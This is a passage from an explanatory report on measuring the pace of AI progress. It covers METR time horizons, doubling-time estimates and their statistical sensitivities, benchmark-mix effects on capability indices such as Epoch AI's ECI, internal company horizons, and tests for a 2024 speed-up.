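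Games between strong engines have the opposite problem. They nearly always end in draws from the normal starting position, so a better engine may gain hardly any points. Tournament organisers therefore start the games from unbalanced positions. If the better engine wins 10% of games from the normal position and draws the rest, it is 35 points ahead. From unbalanced positions, it might win 40%, draw 50% and lose 10%, which puts it 108 points ahead. Changing the starting position roughly triples the gap between the same two engines.

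Winning is the purpose of chess, but most of the work people want from AI is not a contest. Lewis points out that if one model beats another on 99.9% of coding problems, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but this doesn't make it 1,000 times better at coding. Its programs might be only slightly faster or tidier each time.

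## How are time horizons computed, and how firm is the doubling time?

METR's time horizons express AI ability in human working time, which, unlike a rating point, has meaning outside its own scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes and that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

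A model with a 50-minute horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 50 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human times to a doubling time

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it hires to attempt each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

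METR then gives AI models the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and records every attempt as a pass or a fail. Most published horizons use a suite of 228 tasks, ranging from ones that would take a person about a second to ones that would take more than 20 hours.

The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. If a task takes people a time t, the model's chance of success is

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

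where σ is the same logistic curve as in the ECI. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The main difference from the ECI is the source of the difficulties. Epoch AI infers them from the models' scores, while METR uses the logarithm of human time.

Suppose that h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time:

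80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon follows from the 50% horizon and the slope and isn't an independent measurement. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and about a tenth when it is 0.6. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model does better on long tasks that it usually fails, because those successes flatten the curve.

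Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

Each unit of log₂ h is one doubling, so the doubling time is 1/b. The calculation doesn't use release dates before this step, so the fitted curves don't force the horizons to grow exponentially. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

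### One method, several doubling times

The seven-month figure is now mainly of historical interest. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, which replaced the original 170 tasks with 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table compares the doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gives them for both versions.

| Start of the trend | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
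|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and used their old estimates in both trends.

The time horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, 6.9-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. So the choice of starting date matters more than the choice of suite. The shorter doubling times since 2024 could mean that progress sped up, or they could come from the join between METR's sets of short and long tasks.

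The new suite made the trend since 2023 steeper because it lowered the estimated horizons of early models and raised those of recent ones. The first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and a later GPT-4 version from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. The gap between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 therefore grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5, with no change to either model. METR thinks that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that it lacked a strict rule for choosing them.

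In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse if the work called for judgement. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months (110 days). This is shorter than version 1.1's estimate for the period since 2023 but longer than its estimate for the period since 2024, so it doesn't by itself show that the pace changed in 2026.

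### Twelve hours, give or take

METR needed longer tasks because few of its existing ones were still too hard for the best models. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

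The interval comes from bootstrapping over task families, tasks and attempts, so it mainly reflects how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. The suite has few long tasks, so the horizon depends heavily on them. People have completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest.

The same problem affected weaker models earlier. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) notes that frontier horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a horizon above one hour. But its fitted horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests.

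The bootstrap also doesn't account for uncertainty about METR's assumptions. Alexander Barry, a statistician, tested several of these assumptions for METR (2026). Each row of the table corresponds to one change to the standard analysis of Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12.0 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for random errors in human times | 7.6 hours |

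Every alternative is inside the interval but lower than the headline figure. Using the same slope for all models has the strongest support because it gave the best predictions for task families that Barry had left out of the fit.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public tasks in machine-learning research. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 0 to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

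If the true horizon were 8 hours instead of 12, the difference would be 0.6 doublings, or about two and a half months at the pace since 2023. An error of that size is too small to change a trend covering several years, but it could create or remove an apparent jump between two successive models.

### Why passing more tasks can lower the horizon

Barry also altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

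The cause is the shape of the curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and a steep logistic curve assigns such failures almost no chance. METR chooses the curve that makes the recorded results most likely, and an outcome with a predicted chance p adds −ln p to the curve's total error. A failure adds 6.9 if the curve gave it a 0.1% chance, but 3.0 if the curve gave it a 5% chance. A few unexpected failures on easy tasks are enough to make a shallower curve fit better.

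A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Results on tasks of 50 or 100 hours could correct this, but version 1.1 has no tasks above 30 hours. The next table shows the two curves for Opus 4.6, with slopes of about 0.6 and 0.92 calculated from Barry's 50% and 80% horizons.

| Task length | Chance of success, real results | Chance of success, all short tasks passed |
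|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

Passing the short tasks makes the curve steeper. The new curve crosses the old one at about five hours, so its predictions are higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones. The 80% horizon almost doubles, from about 70 minutes to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, METR's other headline number, falls even though the model has improved.

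Only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in its 50% horizon, because it was the model closest to the end of the suite. A flaw in METR's own software had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the software penalised steep slopes, which lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, but that METR's corrected doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, almost the same as the 131 days in January.

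### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's length as exact, although people differ widely in how fast they work. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. With this much noise, the longest task lengths in the data are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

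A constant error wouldn't affect the doubling time at all. If every human time is too long by a factor c, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

The whole line moves up, but its slope stays the same.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in human times at every step of the calculation, even for tasks with few or no successful attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

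METR also ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But someone who gives up after six hours still provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, while Barry's correction for random errors lowered them, so it is unclear whether METR's horizons are too long or too short overall.

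Errors that grow with task length could change the doubling time, but a wide range of task lengths limits their effect. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings. An error that rises gradually from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of 2.3 on the longest amounts to 1.2 of those doublings, so it would change the long-run doubling time by only about 7%.

Recent trends are more sensitive to errors in task times. Suppose the measured frontier horizon rises from 3 hours to 12 in six months, a doubling every three months. If people actually need only 6 hours for the tasks that METR lists at 12, the horizon has doubled only once in that time. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with warning that METR could misjudge the 2025 acceleration for this reason, because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times.

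ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias that METR's public data can't rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, its time estimates for those tasks would be too low for a typical professional. METR would then have underestimated the newest models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### Constant doubling or acceleration

A doubling time describes the whole trend only if horizons grow exponentially. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four curves to the version 1.1 results. One had a constant doubling time, estimated at 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). Two allowed the doubling time to shrink, and the fourth levelled off.

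All four curves fitted the past about equally well, but their forecasts were far apart. Moss's average date for a one-month horizon is September 2028 with constant doubling and November 2027 with a quadratic curve, in which doublings get faster. For a 125-year horizon, the dates are July 2032 with constant doubling and December 2029 with the quadratic curve.

METR researchers replied that results going back to 2019 would favour constant doubling or something slightly faster. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none of them fitted a visible kink in the data well. The average pace is therefore much better established than any claim that the doubling time is shrinking. This is expected with noisy data, because a change of pace is the difference between two slopes, each with its own error.

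Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. METR researchers objected that their curve already reflects some of that variation, and Moss withdrew part of the criticism. A similar statistical model built by a METR collaborator gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. An error of this kind mostly shifts the level of the trend, so it leaves claims about what AI can do reliably much weaker than claims about its pace.

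The doubling time also depends on the success rate that models must reach. METR requires the same rate at every task length, but people also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By this definition, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

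The reason is that the new horizon is the point where two sloping curves meet. If h_A and β_A are the AI's horizon and slope, and h_H and β_H are the human ones, the curves cross at a task length t given by

ln t = (β_A ln h_A − β_H ln h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

With invented slopes of 0.6 for the AI and 0.4 for people, the logarithm of the new horizon is 3 ln h_A − 2 ln h_H. Each doubling of the AI's ordinary horizon, h_A, then multiplies the new horizon by eight, so the new horizon doubles three times as fast. The closer the two slopes are, the larger the multiplier. A trend this sensitive to the slopes is a poor basis for judging how fast AI is improving, even if comparing AI with people is natural.

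### Minutes and difficulty

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would then be as big a step in difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the length by 10. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 AI models on version 1.1.

They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that longer tasks be at least as hard on average as shorter ones. The relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in task length from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

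Their main version is also an item response model. It gives each task its own difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes humans, on the task's family and on chance. It also accounts for how often a model's repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

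On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, the new estimates predicted unseen task families better than a version of METR's method with one slope for all models. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. In the flat band, a small rise in ability moves the 50% point a long way, which probably helps explain why the GPT-4 horizons changed so much between METR's two suites. For the strongest models, all the methods gave nearly the same curves.

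Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's graph, but they found that, oddly, METR's published horizons match their estimates of model ability more closely than their estimates of time horizons. Their item response model produces both, with ability measured in log-odds. Once shifted and rescaled, the ability estimates match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

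On a logarithmic axis, METR's graph is therefore nearly a graph of ability in log-odds, labelled in minutes. Its slope is a more meaningful measure of success on METR's tasks because the flat band doesn't distort it, but the minutes can be taken less literally. The match depends on the straight line being roughly right over the whole suite, and nobody knows whether that will hold for longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rises between one week of work and one month, a future model could pass through that range quickly without improving much.

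### A line or an exponential

Plotting the share of METR's tasks that each model solves gives a much less dramatic graph than plotting time horizons. A commenter on shash42's post compared these shares with the horizons of three models from 2025. The horizons in the table are METR's estimates on the original suite.

| Model | Share of tasks solved | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 94 |
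| GPT-5 | 70% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 |

The share rises by 4 percentage points and then 5, while the horizon rises by 44 minutes and then 151. Someone could report that a year of enormous investment raised the share by less than ten points, or that the horizon tripled in about seven months. From o3 to Opus 4.5, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 points in the share.

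The spacing of the tasks explains this exchange rate. Suppose METR's tasks were spread evenly over the nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. A model that solved every task shorter than its horizon and none longer would gain 100/17, or about 6 percentage points, each time its horizon doubled. Linear growth in the score would therefore correspond to exponential growth in the horizon.

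Time horizon is so closely linked to overall accuracy that shash42 could recover the exponential trend from the models' accuracy and the list of task lengths, without knowing which tasks the models had solved. Shash42 suspected that the logistic curve had caused the exponential trend. A METR researcher replied by fitting a different curve, which also produced an exponential. The researcher thinks the trend arises because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the share of tasks solved rises at a roughly steady rate.

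The first is a choice by the people who built the suite, and the second is a discovery about AI. If models had stopped improving, both measures would have stopped rising. If the share solved had risen more and more slowly, the horizon could have grown more slowly than an exponential. The results can't settle whether to call the actual trend steady or explosive.

### Why count in hours?

Lewis argues that human task times grow exponentially with difficulty. If so, converting a steady rise in ability into hours always produces exponential growth, as in the four-model example.

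Human times may behave like this because a task at one level of complexity often consists of several tasks from the level below, as a METR researcher suggested in reply to shash42's post. If the simplest task takes 5 minutes and each level combines three tasks from the previous one, the levels take 5, 15, 45 and 135 minutes.

The reply to Lewis is that working time is the right measure because employers pay for hours, not for levels of difficulty. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate. Even shash42, who criticises METR's graph, prefers horizons to accuracy because they bear more directly on automation and the economy. Exponential growth in hours is therefore the relevant trend for someone who wants to know how long a piece of work AI can take over, even if ability in some deeper sense is growing steadily.

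This is a good reason to measure task length in hours, but it doesn't show that a model with twice the horizon is twice as useful. With twice the horizon, a model may need help half as often, but each problem takes longer to fix because the model has written more code and fails in more complicated ways. The METR researcher who made this point guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up long projects by a factor of only about 1.2.

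The link between hours and economic value is also weaker than it looks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

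## How much does the choice of benchmarks change the trend?

METR's task suite consists mainly of software work, and the ECI draws on whichever benchmarks researchers have built and run. AI models improve faster at some skills than at others, so the choice of benchmarks can change how fast an index rises.

Suppose models' knowledge improves by 1 unit a year and their reasoning by 3. An index that weights the two equally rises by 2 units a year. If new benchmarks then shift the weights to 20% knowledge and 80% reasoning, the index rises by 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, or 2.6 units a year. Progress seems to have sped up by 30%, although each skill is still improving at the same rate as before. In the table, the weights change after year 2.

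| Year | Knowledge | Reasoning | Equal weights throughout | New weights, linked | New weights, not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 9.2 | 10.4 |

An analyst who joins the two versions without adjusting them sees a gain of 3.8 units in year 3, because reasoning already has the higher score and now counts for more. Linking the versions so that they agree in year 2 removes 1.2 units of that gain, but the 30% speed-up remains.

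In an item response model, the weights on benchmarks can shift without anyone deciding to change them. A test near its ceiling provides little information about capability, so the estimates depend more on harder reasoning tests as knowledge tests saturate. The fitted slopes can correct for this shift if models of different capability have taken both kinds of test. Suppose two models released a year apart take both, and the newer one leads by 2 log-odds units on the knowledge tests and by 2.6 on the reasoning tests. The fit then gives the reasoning tests slopes 1.3 times as steep, so estimated capability rises by 2 units a year both before and after the shift.

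But suppose that the only models with scores on both the old and new benchmarks are a large and a small model from the same year, and that the large one leads by 2 units in knowledge and 1 in reasoning. Its lead is 1.5 units on the old benchmarks and 1.2 on the new ones, so the fit makes the new slopes 0.8 times as steep as the old ones. The yearly gain on the new benchmarks becomes 2.6 / 0.8, or 3.25 units, and the false speed-up grows from 30% to 63%.

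### How far one dimension goes

In Ho and colleagues' logistic fit, a single capability number for each model accounts for about 86% of the variance in benchmark scores. The rest includes noise and faulty questions as well as real differences in skill.

This is weaker evidence about pace than it sounds. In the example above, knowledge and reasoning rise together, so one dimension would explain all of the variance in the models' skills, yet the pace of the index still depends on the weights. Nearly every skill has improved as AI has advanced, so almost any two will correlate across models of different ages.

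A harder test is whether results on some tasks predict results on others. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, gave 65 models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They then hid 112 of the tasks and predicted how models new to the analysis would score on them. Their best method assumes one general ability that affects every question, plus several narrower ones. From a model's answers to 16 questions, it predicted scores on the hidden tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. A version with a single ability did worse.

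General ability matters a lot, but it isn't the only factor. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, whose arrival is one of the most likely causes of a shift in the mix of skills.

Epoch AI has found a second dimension in its own data too. It called this "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models tended to do well on agentic tasks and less well on vision and mathematics.

The four-axis version of the ECI goes further. It gives each model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark four weights, k₁ to k₄, which set how much each ability counts. With a guessing rate g and a difficulty d, the formula is

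expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + k₃θ₃ + k₄θ₄ − d)

Its developers wanted to put people on the same scale as AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index can rank the two benchmarks by difficulty in a way that fits both people and these models.

The developers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most on each:

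| Axis | Typical benchmarks | What the fit shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Human experts still lead |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Models have probably passed every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | The frontier seems to be accelerating with the latest releases |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | No frontier model has taken the tests that best define this axis |

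The frontier showed no sign of slowing on any of the first three axes. But the developers had very little data for estimating four abilities, with only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different axes, so the developers assumed that more expert groups of people are at least as good at everything as less expert groups, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, with larger improvements after longer gaps. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

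The assumption about model families pulls estimates for poorly measured models towards steady improvement over time, so it could partly hide a real speed-up or slowdown. The original ECI method avoids this problem by ignoring release dates, but its trend is noisier as a result. However, the four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional fit, so the extra axes capture something real.

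### Refitting the index on part of the data

The most direct way to test whether the choice of benchmarks matters is to remove some and refit the index. The four-axis study refit the ordinary one-dimensional index without eight benchmarks that people find easy, and its scores for leading models differed from Epoch AI's. But it also added other benchmarks and human test-takers, and treated each effort setting as a separate model, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the choice of benchmarks.

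Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two use subsets of the general index's benchmarks. The cybersecurity index adds many benchmarks of its own. To get a domain score, a model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain.

Epoch AI scales all the domain indices to the general index, so a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The domain indices therefore show which models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at programming.

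Comparing the pace of progress between domains is similarly difficult because the unit of an item response scale is arbitrary, so the comparison needs a way to convert points in mathematics to points in software. If the conversion is based on the models' general scores, the method itself will make total growth look about the same in every domain. A domain index can still show when progress in that domain sped up.

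### Horizons in other fields

Time horizons are measured in units of time, which don't depend on other benchmarks, so fields are easier to compare. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from published results on nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method, doubled about every 20 months.

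A constant gap like this amounts to a delay. If horizons double every four months, a field whose horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter is about 21 to 27 months behind, which agrees with METR's estimate of around two years.

Differences in doubling time have a larger effect, because they make the overall trend depend on the mix of fields. Horizons on a mock high-school math competition exam doubled about every three months, or four times a year, while self-driving horizons doubled 0.6 times a year. An index that averaged the logarithms of the two horizons with equal weights would double every 5.2 months, or every 3.6 months if math had 80% of the weight.

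Many of METR's estimates are rough. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR had to assume how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. It used the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6 log-odds units per doubling of task length. OSWorld, the computer-use test, shows how much the assumed slope matters. Its best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, a gain of 2.1 log-odds units. If all its tasks were equally long, a slope of 0.6 would mean that the length of tasks AI can handle doubled 3.5 times, or once every 3.4 months. With a slope of 1.2, the same scores would mean a doubling every 6.9 months.

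In some fields, length is only weakly related to difficulty. On a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that decline gives a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a question about a long video isn't much harder than one about a short video. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison.

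METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its sample leaves out most work. The benchmarks barely test the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world, one of the harder cases, was only about two minutes.

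### Work that is hard to check

Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark quickly. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Progress may therefore be faster on these benchmarks than on work that needs human judgement. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own evidence of a speed-up, which comes mainly from programming and mathematics.

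Kinniment and colleagues included judgement tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

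These grades show improvement but not its speed, because they are ordinal and there are only two of them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

A percentage score doesn't solve the problem if the test is small. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Other human researchers agreed on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%.

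The test has only 92 pairs, so chance can move a score of 60% by about 5 percentage points in either direction. A future model would have to score much higher before anyone could be confident it had improved. The pairs are also a favourable selection, because Baig and colleagues kept those on which researchers felt strongly and tended to agree. Many real research decisions are less clear-cut and may have no agreed answer to score against.

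### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also measure how often their models succeed at the work that employees give them. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses an AI classifier to read records of coding sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and decide whether the agent succeeded. It leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several bands of task length. However, over the last six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band.

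The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled "The jagged frontier", reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) similarly concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. It adds that AI is automating some parts of the work but that humans remain involved.

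Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI companies' internal results contradict the benchmark trends. He converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with the horizons from those internal results. For comparable models, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the frontier as of 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

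The ratio of 133 is the weaker comparison. It is four times the ratio for comparable models, and it relies on a 26.7-hour horizon converted from an ECI score rather than measured. METR considered even measured horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it was using at the time. The ratios of 33 and 41 also come from converted ECI scores, but they compare similar models.

Even then, METR's hours and OpenAI's hours are different. METR times people who are new to a task, such as a contractor or a new employee, and thinks an expert who already knew the project would be faster. OpenAI's classifier estimates times for work inside a company whose researchers know the code. If those researchers needed only a third of a newcomer's time, a six-hour METR task would take them two hours, and the gap would shrink by a factor of 3.

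Human help also complicates the comparison, because METR's agents work alone. Counting assisted successes would make an internal time horizon too long by METR's standard. Counting every intervention as a failure could make it too short, because researchers may interrupt an agent only after changing their minds about what they want.

Some requests may also be impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist, and even a small share of these can make an agent's 80% horizon much shorter. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Suppose its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. Compared with its 80% horizon if every request were possible, its horizon is a little under half as long when 10% are impossible and a fifth as long when 15% are. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

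A factor of 33 is a poor estimate of the gap, but Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can reliably do at work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

A constant gap leaves the doubling time unchanged, so whether the gap is growing matters more for the pace of progress than its size. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts, which would be a more serious problem for that trend.

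Four months is a short period, however, and the mix of work was changing. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly give agents longer, higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length accounts for part of this change, but not for differences between tasks of the same length. Suppose researchers first request equal numbers of training-run checks and complex inference coding tasks. At the reported success rates of 79% and 25%, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If coding tasks grew to 80% of requests, the overall rate would fall to 36%, even though the agents were no worse at either task. The changing mix distorts the trend as the shift from knowledge to reasoning did, but here it makes progress look too slow.

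### Tests that follow the models

Benchmark designers have to predict how fast AI will improve, because a test is useless if models can already pass it or won't begin to solve it for ten years. Most designers therefore choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. If their forecasts are right, each new benchmark goes from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in about the same time, whatever the pace of progress, because designers who expect faster progress set harder tasks. So how quickly benchmarks saturate partly measures how well their designers predicted the pace.

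Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, are built by testing draft questions on the best current models and keeping the ones that the models get wrong. Scores can then jump even if models haven't improved. Suppose that a model always answers 400 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, always misses another 400, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. If it answers 500 correctly and the designers remove those, it scores 0% on the other 500. But 100 of those are questions it had an even chance of answering correctly, so a new model of the same ability would score about 10%.

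The choice of fields has a more lasting effect. METR thinks it plausible that designers favour fields in which models are about to improve, which would bias its comparison towards fast progress. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". These criteria are sensible, but researchers have little reason to keep running a benchmark on which every model scores nearly zero. Such scores also have little influence in an item response model. A field in which AI was making no progress could therefore be almost absent from the index, and the trend would describe only the fields in which AI was improving.

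Tasks from people's ordinary work avoid some of this bias, because nobody selects them for being just beyond current models. But employees still decide which tasks are worth giving to an agent, and their choices change as agents improve. Testing each new model on the same sample of these tasks would separate agents' progress from changes in what people ask them to do.

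## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The best-documented change in the pace of AI progress is a speed-up in 2024. The ECI's trend became steeper that year, and METR's time horizons began to double faster. People disagree about whether the speed-up came from changes in the models, the tests, or both.

### Testing a trend for a break

A break is a date at which the slope of a fitted trend changes. To look for one, analysts first fit a single straight line to the frontier:

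y = a + bt

Here y is the frontier score and t is the date. They then fit a line with one bend, at date t₀:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)

The slope is b before t₀ and b + c afterwards. A computer tries many dates for t₀ and keeps the one whose fit has the smallest total squared error.

A bent line never fits worse than a straight one, because it becomes straight when c is zero. Two common criteria for comparing the fits, AIC and BIC, therefore add a penalty for each parameter, and lower scores are better. The penalty is 2 in AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of data points in BIC. Searching over many dates makes it more likely that a bend will appear by chance, and neither penalty fully accounts for this.

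A harder test is to fit each curve to the early data, predict the next few months, then add one more model and repeat. The best curve has the smallest average error over all the rounds. For example, on the scores that Epoch AI listed in September 2026, a straight line through the five frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 130 for mid-December 2024. OpenAI's o1 came out that month and scored 142.7, nearly 13 points higher.

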